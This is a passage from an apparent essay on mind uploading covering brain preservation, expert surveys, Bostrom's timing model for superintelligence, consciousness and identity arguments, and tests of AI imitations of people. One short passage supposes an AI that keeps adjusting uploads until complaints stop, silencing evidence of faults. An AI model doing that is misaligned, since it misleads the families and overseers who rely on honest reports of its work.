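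The forecasters are also answering different questions. The memo's total is the time a determined, well-funded project would need, while the Metaculus question is whether anyone will have finished one. Emulation research now gets perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year, according to the memo. After AGI, a $10 billion project to upload one person would compete for money with cures for cancer and dementia. It couldn't repay investors by selling the upload's labour, because AI labour would be cheaper. These funding problems make the 1% easier to understand, but one very rich person, or one superintelligence with resources to spare, might pay for the project anyway.

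Laws and caution would slow uploading further. Amodei points out that regulators approved the COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, far faster than usual, and thinks two would have been enough. Even with strong results, he allows about a year from start to finish for a new drug. Regulators would be much more reluctant to approve a procedure that destroys a living patient's brain than they were to approve a vaccine, although scanning people who had already died would avoid part of the problem. Governments might also ban the creation of digital minds, which would cover conscious uploads as well as conscious AI. When Caviola and Saad asked about a moratorium of this kind until 2040, opinions were mixed but leaned slightly in favour.

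The forecasts also differ in how much time they allow for mistakes. If a project has 24 steps and each has a 95% chance of working as planned, the whole project goes to plan only 29% of the time. The memo's shortest total is for a project in which nothing goes wrong, and one early mistake can add far more than a few months. Schons mentions that modellers may need to know hundreds of kinds of molecule at each neuron, rather than the few they now hope will be enough. At four to six kinds per round of staining, 200 kinds would take 33 to 50 rounds. With the same 16,000 microscopes, the one-year scan would then take 33 to 50 years, if the tissue survived that much washing.

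## Preserving brains now for a later AI to upload

Brain preservation is a plan for the many people who, even on the fastest schedules, will die before anyone can upload them. Technicians would fix the brain's fine structure with chemicals at death, keep the brain cold, and leave the scanning and emulation to a future AI. The plan works only if the stored tissue holds everything that AI needs.

### Fixing a brain instead of freezing it

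The plan assumes that a brain that has stopped working still holds its owner's memories. Surgery provides good evidence for this. In some operations, doctors cool patients deeply and stop their circulation, which halts the brain's electrical activity. The patients wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely unchanged, as do some people rescued from avalanches. *Structural brain preservation*, a 2024 review, infers that long-term memory and personality lie in the brain's structure, which can outlast a pause in its activity. Short-term memories probably do not survive.

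Cryonics, the older practice, relies on cold alone. Asterisk's *Brain Freeze* describes how Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, treats a member who has just died. Helpers cool the body, inject a blood thinner and press on the chest to keep blood moving. Alcor's team then connects a heart bypass machine, replaces the blood with a clear solution, and slowly adds cryoprotectant, a chemical antifreeze. The body is usually then stored in liquid nitrogen at −196°C. *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992) says that a body at that temperature is stable, but that freezing does damage no current medicine can reverse. Cryoprotectant also shrinks the brain by drawing water out of it, which makes synapses hard to see and neurons hard to trace.

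In aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, technicians pump a fixative through the blood vessels before cooling the brain. The fixative binds proteins together in place, which stops decay and lets the cryoprotectant enter without disturbing the structure much. No existing technology can undo these bonds, so a fixed brain cannot be restarted by warming it. This is a serious drawback for someone who hopes to wake in their own body, but it hardly matters for uploading, since a scanner needs only the structure.

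### What preserved brains have kept

The Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, offered a prize in the early 2010s for preserving the fine structure of a whole mammal's brain in a way that should last at least a century. A team at the company 21st Century Medicine won it with this method, for a rabbit brain in 2016 and a pig brain in 2018. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) describes the judging. Examiners took samples from any area that looked poorly preserved and from others chosen arbitrarily, imaged them with electron microscopes, and checked that a person could follow each neuron's branches away from its synapses without a break. They therefore inferred the condition of the whole brain from samples, though they chose some of those samples to find damage.

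In animal experiments, researchers can start preserving the brain while the animal is anaesthetised and its heart is still beating. With people, they have to wait for a declaration of death, and by then blood has begun to clot and block the small vessels that should carry the fixative. In February 2018 Nectome, a startup led by members of the prize-winning team, began fixing an elderly woman's brain two and a half hours after her death, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

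Nectome's 2026 experiments on pigs suggest that this was far too late. After letting the heart stop, as it would in a physician-assisted death, the team had to start washing out the blood and adding fixative within about 14 minutes. Preservation failed when they waited around 18 minutes. Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* describes the work as a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. No one has yet shown preservation of this quality across a whole human brain.

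Intact structure is only indirect evidence of intact memory. The most direct test so far used worms, which kept learned behaviours after researchers cooled them to a glassy state and revived them. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of the worm researchers, notes that nobody has independently replicated the result and that a human brain has almost 300 million times as many neurons. The worms also did not go through fixation, which would have killed them. Nobody has done the equivalent test on a fixed brain, which would be to read a known memory out of it.

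Fixation also has to preserve the right molecules, since a map of the wiring may not be enough. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, expect fixation to hold proteins, fats and genetic material in place across the brain. It destroys the electrical and chemical gradients across membranes, but an emulation could probably re-establish typical ones.

### What was on offer in 2026

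Several hundred people are in storage worldwide, most of them through cryonics, and thousands more have signed up. Besides Alcor, providers include Tomorrow Biostasis in Europe and Sparks Brain Preservation, an American non-profit.

Nectome wants to offer the version with the best evidence behind it, which requires a planned death. Hoodline's *Portland Brain-Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026) reported in May that the company intended to work within Oregon's Death With Dignity law, which allows doctors to prescribe lethal medication to terminally ill adults. Ethicists who were told of the plan worried about consent and about whether a commercial service fits the law's purpose. A visitor who flew to Oregon to question the team wrote in *Nectome* that early buyers could pay as little as $20,000 until the end of April, a "theoretical" discount of 92%, which implies a full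 price of about $250,000. The visitor bought two places but warned of severe doubts about whether the business would succeed.

Fortune's *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (2018) reported that the MIT Media Lab ended a subcontract with Nectome after press coverage of how the company promoted its technology. Nectome was already taking deposits, including one from Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator. In an older statement, *BPF Video Series Episode 1 of 8*, the Brain Preservation Foundation, which awarded the prize, declined to support offering any preservation method to patients before the methods had been validated and medical ethicists had been consulted.

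### What neuroscientists, doctors and practitioners expect

Three surveys have asked whether preservation could work.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 312 neuroscientists, August to October 2024 | Chance that a well-preserved animal brain would let someone decode at least some long-term memories | Median 41% |
| The same | Chance that an emulation made from it could reproduce the animal's long-term memory | Median 40% |
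| 334 US physicians, October 2025 | Chance that an ideally preserved patient's brain keeps enough information for revival to be possible some day | Median 25.5% |
| 22 preservation practitioners, April to June 2025 | Chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive anyone preserved by 2025 | Mean 62% |

The neuroscientists' answers to the decoding question cluster around 10% and 75%, so few of them gave odds near the median. Their estimate for emulation rose to 62% when the question allowed recordings of the living animal's brain cells before preservation. A healthy person could in principle supply some recordings, but not in nearly that much detail. The neuroscientists' median estimate for when a human emulation would exist was around 2125.

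The physicians' figure comes from Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026), *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*. Their question described a patient whose preservation began within minutes of cardiac arrest, and whose brain scans and biopsies then showed intact structure down to the synapses, with the important molecules in place. The 25.5% is an estimate for this nearly perfect case, which no one has yet achieved in a human. When asked how plausible revival was, 27.9% of the doctors called it somewhat or very plausible and 47.0% somewhat or very implausible. Most doctors are not experts on how memory works, so their answers are better evidence of how they would receive patients' requests than of whether the science is sound. Blood thinners for a dying patient who wants better preservation were acceptable to 70.7%. If the patient had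 chosen an assisted death, 44.3% would let the procedure start before the heart stops, and 28.8% would not.

The practitioners have the most experience and the strongest reasons for optimism, but they still listed many ways preservation could fail. On average, they estimated a 38% chance that even ideal preservation loses too much, a 36% chance that a person dies too far from a provider, and a 35% chance that technicians carry out the procedure too badly. McKenzie and colleagues warn against multiplying these figures because the risks are correlated.

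All three surveys share two authors, Andrew McKenzie and Emil Kendziorra, who work for preservation organisations. The invitation to the neuroscientists mentioned only a survey about memory, which limits self-selection by enthusiasts, but only about 8% of those invited responded.

### The case for speed, and how preservation changes it

McKenzie and colleagues suggest that wider use of preservation could relieve the pressure to develop powerful AI before today's people die of old age. That pressure has a careful defence in Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day. He counts only the interests of people alive now. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could hold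 everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody, launching lengthens the average life when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

Preservation raises life expectancy without superintelligence. Suppose that human scientists would eventually learn to revive preserved people without superintelligence, and that each person has a 25% chance of benefiting and would then live as long as in Bostrom's good outcome. Life expectancy without superintelligence is then 40 + 0.25 × 1,400 = 390 years, and the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls to about 72%. That is still very high, so preservation alone doesn't make the gamble look bad on these assumptions.

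It matters more to the question of how long to wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, people die at a rate *m*₀ of 1/40 a year before launch and *m*₁ of 1/1,400 afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at *p* and shrinks at a rate *r* as safety research advances. The wait that gives people the most expected years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best wait is about eight months. Beyond that, the deaths during the wait outweigh the benefit of the added safety.

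That model counts only the people still alive at launch, a share e^(−*m*₀*t*) of those alive today. If those who die first have a chance *q* of being revived after a successful launch, the share who benefit becomes

e^(−*m*₀*t*) + *q*(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)).

With the same risk and the same safety progress, the best wait grows to about three years when *q* is 25% and to more than seven when it is 50%. The wait is longer because people lose less by dying, so there is less reason to hurry.

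Bostrom leaves preservation out, but he examines a related case in which medicine cuts death rates before launch. This makes the best pause longer, though not dramatically so if people discount future years by 3% annually and most safety gains come soon after AGI exists. The same limits would apply to preservation. He also stresses that his models do not by themselves support any policy.

The argument is most persuasive to people who share Bostrom's focus on those already alive. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations already has reason to accept long delays, because extinction would prevent all of those lives. Preservation may also not change AI companies' behaviour much, since they have an incentive to race for money and power whether or not anybody is dying. It could still weaken "people are dying" as a public argument against slowing down.

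### Few takers, uncertain revival

This all depends on *q* for the whole population, which is close to zero today. If 1% of dying people chose preservation and each had a 25% chance of revival, the best wait in the example above would lengthen by about a week. Good preservation requires people to die at a known time with a prepared team present, which excludes anyone who dies suddenly or lives where assisted dying is illegal. Dementia may destroy the information in a patient's brain long before death. People could also refuse preservation even if it were free, because their families would still lose them for decades and they may not believe an upload would be them.

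Information loss during preservation is the objection that better AI cannot overcome. A superintelligence might correct distortions, or infer a molecule's position from the shapes around it, but it cannot recover a detail if brains that differed in that detail look the same after preservation. It could still produce a convincing person without that detail. Nobody will know which molecules matter until someone emulates an animal with its memories intact, and by then the people in storage will have been preserved with whatever procedure was available when they died.

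Someone also has to look after the brains and eventually pay to revive them. The practitioners gave a 33% average chance that a storage organisation fails, 32% that humans go extinct first, and 26% that nobody ever develops a revival method even though one is possible. One respondent feared that revival would stay too expensive for so long that everyone would forget the brains. *Questioning assumptions*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that $200 invested now might eventually pay for revival, just as the price of reading a genome has fallen to about that amount. At 5% a year above inflation, $200 becomes about $26,000 in a century. That is less than a ten-thousandth of what a year of detailed emulation would cost on present hardware, and the scan would cost extra.

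Revival could also go badly. A preserved person might wake on a computer controlled by somebody who does not have their interests in mind. McKenzie and colleagues count this among the main worries about emulation. Some of their respondents expect AI to take over before anyone is revived. Faulty update rules could produce a confused or suffering copy, and whoever runs it could restart it as often as they like. People can leave instructions about when and how to revive them, but once in storage they cannot change those instructions or check that anyone is following them.

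## What makes an upload faithful to the person

Anyone who leaves instructions for their revival has to decide what would count as success. Asking for a "faithful" upload is too vague, because the word can refer to the upload's wiring, behaviour, experience or identity, and an upload could be faithful in some of these ways but not others.

### Six claims about an upload

| Claim | What has to be true | How it can hold without the next claim |
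|---|---|---|
| Same structure | The upload starts with the brain's wiring, synapse strengths and important molecules | A map of the worm's wiring does not reveal how its neurons compute |
| Same dynamics | Its state changes by the brain's own rules, from milliseconds to weeks | A poor virtual body could feed it the wrong signals, so that it acts out of character |
| Same behaviour over minutes | It speaks and acts as the person might have in the same situation | A frozen emulation could hold a normal conversation but learn nothing from it |
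| Same development over years | It learns, forgets and changes as the person might have after the same experiences | If consciousness depends on biology, it could mature normally and feel nothing |
| Same consciousness | It has the kind of experiences the person would have had | An identical twin could have matching experiences and still be someone else |
| Same person | The original survives as the upload | |

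The roadmap that Sandberg and Bostrom wrote for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2008 shows how structure, dynamics and behaviour are connected. It describes a system by two equations:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*(*t*), *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)).

For a brain, *x* is its state, *I* is the input from the senses, *f* is the rule by which the state changes, *O* is what the person says and does, and *g* is the rule by which the state produces *O*. An upload with the same starting state, *f*, *g* and inputs as the person will behave and develop as the person would. But an upload with the wrong *f* can also produce the right *O* for a while, if its makers have adjusted *g* to compensate.

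Faithfulness cannot require an upload to behave exactly as the person would. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so a tiny difference between a brain and its upload could soon make their behavior diverge. The roadmap suggests a weaker standard, which requires only that the upload's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. An upload that met this standard would say something the person could equally well have said, though not necessarily what they would have said.

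Some of the roadmap's own success levels are looser. An "individual brain emulation" must keep most of the person's memories and skills and resemble the original brain more than any other. An upload with a noticeably different temperament could pass, since it might still resemble the original more than anyone else. Sandberg and Bostrom listed consciousness and personal identity as further levels but did not examine them, and they thought it was not obvious how these relate to the other levels.

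Which claims matter depends on what the upload is for. A neuroscientist needs the right structure and dynamics. A dying parent might want a stand-in to look after the family, which requires the right behaviour and development. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater, 2021) mentions this as a reason to want an upload even if it is only a clone. Someone who hopes to survive needs consciousness and identity above all, and could tolerate some errors elsewhere, since people survive strokes that change their memory and temperament.

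### Four hard cases

An upload with the right wiring and fast signalling but slightly wrong learning rules would drift over the years. If its daily errors were random, they would partly cancel, and five years of them would add up to about 43 times one day's error (the square root of 1,825 days). But a wrong rule can push the same way every day, which would make the total 1,825 times one day's error. The upload would drift less if it included the mechanisms that pull living brains back towards normal.

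This upload might still be the same person, just as someone who takes a mood-altering drug for years remains the same person, but it would be a poor guide to who they would otherwise have become. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a forum post on copying people as a way to build safe AI, points out that even a perfect upload would grow apart from a surviving original, because the two would lead different lives. The upload should be compared with the person the original would have become if they had lived the upload's life, which nobody can observe.

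A model trained to imitate an upload while using less compute has neither the brain's structure nor its dynamics. It matches the upload's behaviour in the situations it was trained on, but may not in others. The forum post discusses an argument by Yudkowsky that predicting a person is harder than being one. A copy of someone's brain produces one action by running once, but a predictor has to estimate how likely every possible action is. Training could therefore produce a system that, like an actress, works out what the person would do without thinking as they do. Such a system might act quite differently from the person in an unfamiliar situation.

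The argument is weaker when the model imitates an upload instead of a living person. According to the post, prediction and imitation are equally hard for a system with no randomness, and engineers can run an upload that way. They can train the model on the upload's internal states as well as its words. This would improve the imitation, but a model that uses much less compute than the upload must leave out most of those states, and nobody knows which ones matter in the fifth year.

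An AI that builds an upload might also change it on purpose, by correcting a tendency to depression or removing a traumatic memory. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) thinks a person can survive even a complete overhaul of their mind if it happens one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. Therapy usually meets this condition. If the AI edits the upload before running it, nobody lives through the change, so the case for survival depends on how much the AI left unchanged.

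Theories of identity also disagree about which edits matter. According to McKenzie and colleagues, some advocates of emulation think a person consists mainly of their memories. If so, deleting a traumatic memory removes part of the person, while curing depression may remove nothing. Repairing a connection that broke during preservation restores the person, but a builder who has only the scan may be unable to tell that damage from a loss years earlier that shaped who the person became. The upload is unfaithful wherever the AI edited the person, even if the edit is welcome or described as a correction.

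In the last case, which Chalmers calls reconstructive uploading, no brain has been preserved. A superintelligence would work from whatever records exist, such as medical scans, genetic material, video, the person's writings and other people's testimony. He thinks it could reconstruct much of the original, because human brains are so alike that a little information rules out many possibilities. With extensive video and detailed brain images, it might come close to a functional isomorph, a system whose parts play the same causal roles as the parts of the original brain. He regards this as much like ordinary uploading after a delay, so people who would accept an Einstein rebuilt from a brain scan as Einstein could also accept one reconstructed from records.

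That is reasonable if the records include detailed images of the brain, but much less reasonable for someone known only from words. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years produces about 470 million words, or roughly 3 gigabytes of text. Describing a brain's wiring takes a few petabytes, about a million times more. Much of the wiring may not affect who someone is, and video would add information, but many different brains, with different private memories, could still have produced the same words. A superintelligence could choose the most likely of them, but it would be guessing at whatever the person never recorded.

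### Whether an upload would be conscious

Chalmers defends the possibility of conscious uploads by imagining that surgeons replace a brain gradually. His argument runs as follows.

1. Artificial parts can duplicate the workings of every part of the brain that matters.
2. Surgeons could therefore replace the brain one small part at a time, and the person would behave exactly as before at every stage.
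3. Along the way, consciousness would vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay.
4. It would not vanish suddenly, because the whole of it would then depend on one neuron or something even smaller.
5. It would not fade, because someone who had lost much of their experience would be functioning normally and sincerely insisting that nothing had changed.
6. So it would stay, and the finished replacement would be conscious.

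He concludes that consciousness depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. He thinks simulating consciousness is like simulating a computer, which produces a real computer, and unlike simulating a rainstorm, which makes nothing wet.

The argument against fading is a judgement of plausibility. People can be badly wrong about their own experience, as when some patients blinded by brain damage insist that they can see. But those patients also walk into things. The person in Chalmers's example would pass every test of vision, so their mistake would be much stranger. Chalmers accepts only the logical possibility that the process could turn everyone into zombies, people who behave normally and feel nothing.

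His argument covers exact duplicates. It still mostly applies to an upload with slightly wrong learning rules, because the upload's moment-to-moment processing matches the brain's. It hardly applies to a model that only imitates an upload, since such a model has no parts that correspond to neurons.

Biological theorists deny that the right organisation is enough to make an upload faithful. In his 2026 essay *The Cyborg Myth*, the biologist Johannes Jaeger thinks that believers in uploading confuse a useful description of the brain, as a set of components with functions, with the brain itself. A carpenter can replace a plank in a ship because the plank has a fixed job, but a cell's functions depend on its history and surroundings, and Jaeger argues that nobody can list them all in advance.

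His deeper reason is that cells make themselves. Enzymes build the chains that fold into proteins. The chains fold properly only in the right chemical surroundings, and maintaining those requires transporters in the cell's membrane, which are themselves folded proteins. A cell continually remakes its own hardware and basic rules, whereas a computer gets them from outside. Jaeger infers that no program can capture everything a cell might come to do, and that a program copied from somebody's brain would be "just a simulation". He does not object to minds built from some alien chemistry, if it maintains itself in this way.

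Jaeger's real objection is to the assumption that exact duplicates are possible. He says the replacement argument assumes that neurons communicate only by spikes, but Chalmers's 2014 version includes other cells and smaller structures wherever they matter. Jaeger also doubts that a brain could keep working while surgeons replaced its cells. Chalmers imagines a device that learns a neuron's behaviour while the neuron is alive and then takes over, which would make any interruption very short.

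The claim about open-ended cells is harder to answer. Chalmers concedes that if some part of the brain works in a way no computer can reproduce, a computer cannot be an exact duplicate. Jaeger accepts that people can simulate a cell's behaviour, though not all of its possible futures. An upload only needs to keep its errors below the brain's noise. That may be achievable for minutes but is much less certain over decades, during which cells change what they can do. So the objection casts more doubt on whether an upload would develop as the person would have than on whether it would be conscious. To show that an upload would feel nothing, Jaeger would also need to show that experience depends on the behaviour a program leaves out. He treats sentience as a property of self-making organisms, which assumes much of what he needs to prove.

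*The Abstraction Fallacy (2026)*, a paper on Google DeepMind's website, argues that computation is not a physical process in its own right and cannot produce consciousness, because a conscious being must first decide which voltages count as which symbols. A functionalist can reply that the voltages in an upload's hardware affect one another whether or not anyone interprets them, but this reply makes the choice of hardware matter. Chalmers imagines one computing element for each neuron, whereas if an upload ran on today's graphics processors, each would work through millions of neurons in turn. It is unclear whether that preserves the brain's causal organisation. Some people who work on brain preservation think an upload may need neuromorphic hardware, with physical parts arranged like neurons.

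Belrose (2026), in *AIs are not people*, rules out consciousness in any software because people can copy, reset and repeat it, while an organism lives through each moment once. Uploads are software, so the argument would apply to them. But deep cooling during surgery also pauses a brain, and the patients wake up conscious. It would also be odd for an upload's pain today to depend on whether somebody could restore the upload from a backup tomorrow.

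### Whether it would be the same person

Chalmers's argument about consciousness does not show that the original person survives uploading. An exact twin of you would have the same organisation and the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed you, the twin's survival would not save you. Chalmers is unsure about survival and sets out a case for each side.

The pessimistic argument starts with technicians uploading Dave without harming his brain. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave, and most people would say that BioDave keeps Dave's house and friends because he is Dave.

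1. If the original brain survives, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original survives, he is not Dave when technicians destroy the original.
3. So destructive uploading kills Dave.

The University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog supports the first step with a comparison to an embryo that splits into identical twins. If both twins were the original embryo, they would be each other, but one can die while the other lives. Chalmers thinks the optimist's best reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who considered a person whose brain hemispheres are put into two separate bodies. Parfit thought that neither resulting person is identical to the original, but that the original survives in both and that survival is what matters. Others reply that Dave continues as whichever being is most closely related to him, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Whether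 Dave survives would then depend on what happened to a different body.

The optimistic case replaces 1% of Dave's brain each month with an exact silicon duplicate.

1. No single replacement turns Dave into somebody else.
2. So Dave is still Dave after 100 months, when his whole brain is silicon.
3. If he survives a replacement that takes 100 months, he survives one that takes an instant.
4. So Dave survives destructive uploading.

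Anyone who rejects the first step has to say which replacement killed Dave. Surgeons could make the replacements smaller, down to single neurons, and people lose neurons all the time without dying. One could also say that Dave dies by degrees, but then the ordinary turnover of matter in the brain might be killing everyone by degrees. The argument is weakest where it moves from gradual to instant replacement. Chalmers speeds the process up from months to hours, minutes and seconds, and finds no point where the difference becomes one of principle. But gradual replacement keeps a single stream of consciousness going, and a pessimist can argue that the person survives because of the stages in between, just as a ship whose planks are all replaced over the years is arguably the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch is not.

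Writers on emulation disagree about whether only gradual replacement preserves the person. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) rejects this idea. *Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) supports it. It treats the self as something that keeps itself going, and recommends replacing parts too small to have any psychological structure of their own. Chalmers is inclined to think a person would survive either destructive or gradual uploading, but he would hesitate before destructive uploading and would happily choose the gradual kind. Gradual replacement requires a working brain, so people whose brains have been chemically fixed, who are the most likely to depend on uploading, would get the version with the weaker case for survival.

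Goldwater thinks both cases overlook what uploading is. To upload something is to send information, as a fax machine does while the paper stays behind. A novel survives if any copy does, because a novel is information, but a painting does not survive as a photograph. A person can therefore be uploaded only if people are information too, and then every copy has an equal claim to be that person, whichever came first. Goldwater takes no position on whether people are information, but he calls Chalmers's defence unsound because Chalmers never treats minds that way. The objection is strong against scanning and copying but less clear against gradual replacement, which sends nothing anywhere and which Goldwater thinks Chalmers is wrong to call uploading.

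In *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, Wang (2026) puts the pessimistic view as a dilemma. If the upload isn't conscious, its continued existence is meaningless, and if it is conscious, the consciousness belongs to the upload and not to "me". His reason is that consciousness is so bound up with the body producing it that no copy of the pattern can carry it on. Someone who accepts the gradual argument would reject that claim.

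Professional philosophers are split on whether a person would survive a teletransporter that destroys them and builds a duplicate from new matter. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that, in a 2020 survey, 35.2% of those who answered leaned towards calling this survival and 40.1% towards calling it death. Their answers probably reflect their theories of identity. In the 2009 version of the survey, 67% of those who thought identity was psychological called it survival, against 12% of those who thought it was biological. Preservation practitioners are more optimistic. Of those McKenzie and colleagues surveyed, 73% at least leaned towards accepting emulation as real revival.

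### What a superintelligence could settle

A superintelligence could answer many of the questions about structure, dynamics and behaviour. The 2008 roadmap assumes that below some level of detail the brain's finer workings stop affecting the larger ones, and animal experiments could show whether such a level exists. Experiments could also test part of Jaeger's argument by checking whether models of living neurons keep predicting their behaviour for months or begin to fail in the open-ended way he expects.

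There are good reasons to think superhuman AI could not settle whether an upload is conscious. As Chalmers says, nobody has a "consciousness meter". An exact functional duplicate behaves like the original whether or not it feels anything, so observing its behaviour would not settle the matter. Jaeger challenges his opponents to test their view by actually replacing a person's neurons, but if the replacements worked as Chalmers imagines, the volunteer would report no change whether or not consciousness survived. In the McGovern Institute article, Lienkaemper adds that even a theory whose predictions held for human brains might not hold for machines. Asking the upload would not help either. One practitioner pointed out that a faithful emulation of somebody enthusiastic about emulation would by definition be enthusiastic, while a sceptic's would be unhappy to learn what it was.

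A superintelligence might be able to settle whether uploads are conscious, because the present confusion may come from human limits. There is no accepted theory of why anything is conscious, and a superintelligence might find one, or find a contradiction that philosophers have missed in one of the rival views. It could also work out why human brains produce the claim that they are conscious. If the explanation depended on a particular feature of the brain, engineers could check whether uploads have it. Finding it would be strong evidence that they are conscious, but not proof, and people would still have to trust the AI's reasoning.

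Identity may be harder for a different reason. Once people know every fact about BioDave and DigiDave, there may be nothing left to discover, and which one is Dave might depend on how we choose to use a word, as with the ship. In that case, a superintelligence could help people work out what they care about, but it could not discover which one is Dave. Chalmers suspects that survival is a deeper question than that. About 15% of the philosophers in the 2020 survey thought that identity involves some further fact beyond biology and psychology, and it is hard to see what experiment would detect such a fact. In practice, people may stop arguing before anybody has settled the matter. Chalmers expects that once friends and relatives have gone through gradual uploading and seem unchanged, the belief that it killed them will come to seem faintly ridiculous.

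Someone who has to choose before then can put rough odds on each part. If they think there is a 50% chance that the upload will work as their brain did, an 80% chance that such an upload would be conscious, and a 50% chance that a conscious one would be them, they have a 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%, chance of surviving. An AI that did the engineering perfectly would raise this to 40%, and it could rise further only if they changed their mind about the philosophy.

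## Whether people could check an upload that AI built

Someone who gives the engineering a 50% chance of working would like to replace that guess with evidence, which could be hard to find if a superhuman AI had worked out the learning rules, traced the neurons and written the model.

1. The AI's methods are too complicated for people to review.
2. The upload's own word that it is the person proves little.
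3. A good imitation can fool friends and family.
4. People have no other way to check.
5. So anyone who accepts an upload is simply trusting the AI that built it.

People already trust many experts whose methods they can't follow, but usually because they can see when those experts fail. When an airliner crashes, investigators find the cause and engineers fix it. A bad upload might talk happily with the family for years without anyone noticing a fault, and the original person, who could best judge the copy, would be dead. Testimony and conversation are therefore weak evidence, as the sceptic says, but people have other ways to check.

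### The upload's own word

One of the practitioners surveyed by McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still be enthusiastic about uploading, but an unfaithful one would be too. Suppose an enthusiast called Ana dies, and an AI makes an emulation that works as her brain did, another with slightly wrong learning rules, and a language model trained on her letters. If her family ask each of them whether it is Ana and whether she is glad she was uploaded, all three will say yes. If Ana had been a doubter, all three would sound uneasy. The answers depend on what Ana thought of uploading, so they don't help her family tell the three apart.

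Complaints are more useful. If an upload can't recognise its sister's voice, or no longer cares for music it used to love, its makers have good reason to look for a fault. But the makers could lose this evidence without meaning to. If an AI keeps adjusting uploads until nobody complains, it will repair some faults and only stop the complaints about others.

A few weeks before the scan, Ana could also memorise six words drawn at random from a list of 2,000 and lock the only written copy in a safe. The chance of guessing them is one in 64 quintillion, so if the upload recites them, the scan must have captured at least that memory. The language model trained on her letters would fail this test unless the AI had read the words from the scan and passed them on. Passing would therefore show that the memory survived, but not that the upload remembers things the way Ana did.

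### How easily imitations fool friends

AI can already imitate particular people to some extent without a brain scan. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer a standard survey of social attitudes as that person would. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), the model in the 2024 version reproduced people's answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later.

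The current version of the study uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model matched 69.4% of people's answers from the interview alone, and 72.8% when it also had their answers to other survey questions. People matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time. Picking the most common answer to every question would score 59.3%, so the model's scores overstate how good the imitation is. With the interview alone, the model closed about half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and with the survey answers as well it closed about two-thirds. In games played for real money, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than guessing the average for everyone.

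Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) found much less. They built a "digital twin" of each participant from the person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put the people and their twins through 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The correlation between a person's response and the twin's averaged 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The twins were 74.8% accurate, about the same as a model given only basic facts such as age, sex and income (74.6%).

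The two studies asked different kinds of questions. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that repeated the interview, but the interviews still contained the answers to about one in ten of the remaining questions, and enough information to infer the answers to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues asked about new situations, such as whether someone would share a particular article. Newer models may also explain some of the difference in results. Still, imitations seem to be best at reproducing opinions a person has already voiced and worst at predicting what the person would do in unfamiliar circumstances, where an upload would spend much of its life.

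A family would more naturally test an upload by talking to it, and imitations already do fairly well in conversation. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an experiment in which 25 experts on the philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to pick out his real answer to each question from a set that also included four written by GPT-3, an early language model trained on his work. They were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

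*IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on people's message histories, using less than $5 of computing. Acquaintances and relatives then chatted for three minutes with either a model or the real person. When chatting with the best model, they mistook it for the person 44.4% of the time. They recognised the real person only 70.5% of the time.

Friends are better than strangers at telling a person from an imitation, but they are not very reliable. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) showed people real replies from a volunteer mixed with imitations trained on ten years of the volunteer's messages. Seven people who had been friends with the volunteer for at least three years picked the real replies most often, while five strangers preferred some of the imitations. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) had groups of three friends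 play a game in which one tried to work out which of the other two was impersonating the other. They got it right in 17 of 30 rounds, about what guessing would give, and those who got it wrong were on average 72% sure. When an AI impersonated the study's lead author, his friends and colleagues chose the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, which is too few rounds to distinguish the result from chance.

Fooling a family would be much harder for an impostor than passing these experiments, which used text, lasted minutes and mostly kept to set topics. Wellyanto and colleagues also barred questions about shared private memories, whereas a widow would have years and could ask anything. But the impostors ran on models that are now old, and none had a scan of the person they imitated. A superhuman AI would have the scan, which would contain many of the private memories, so the advantage that close friends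 have today may not last.

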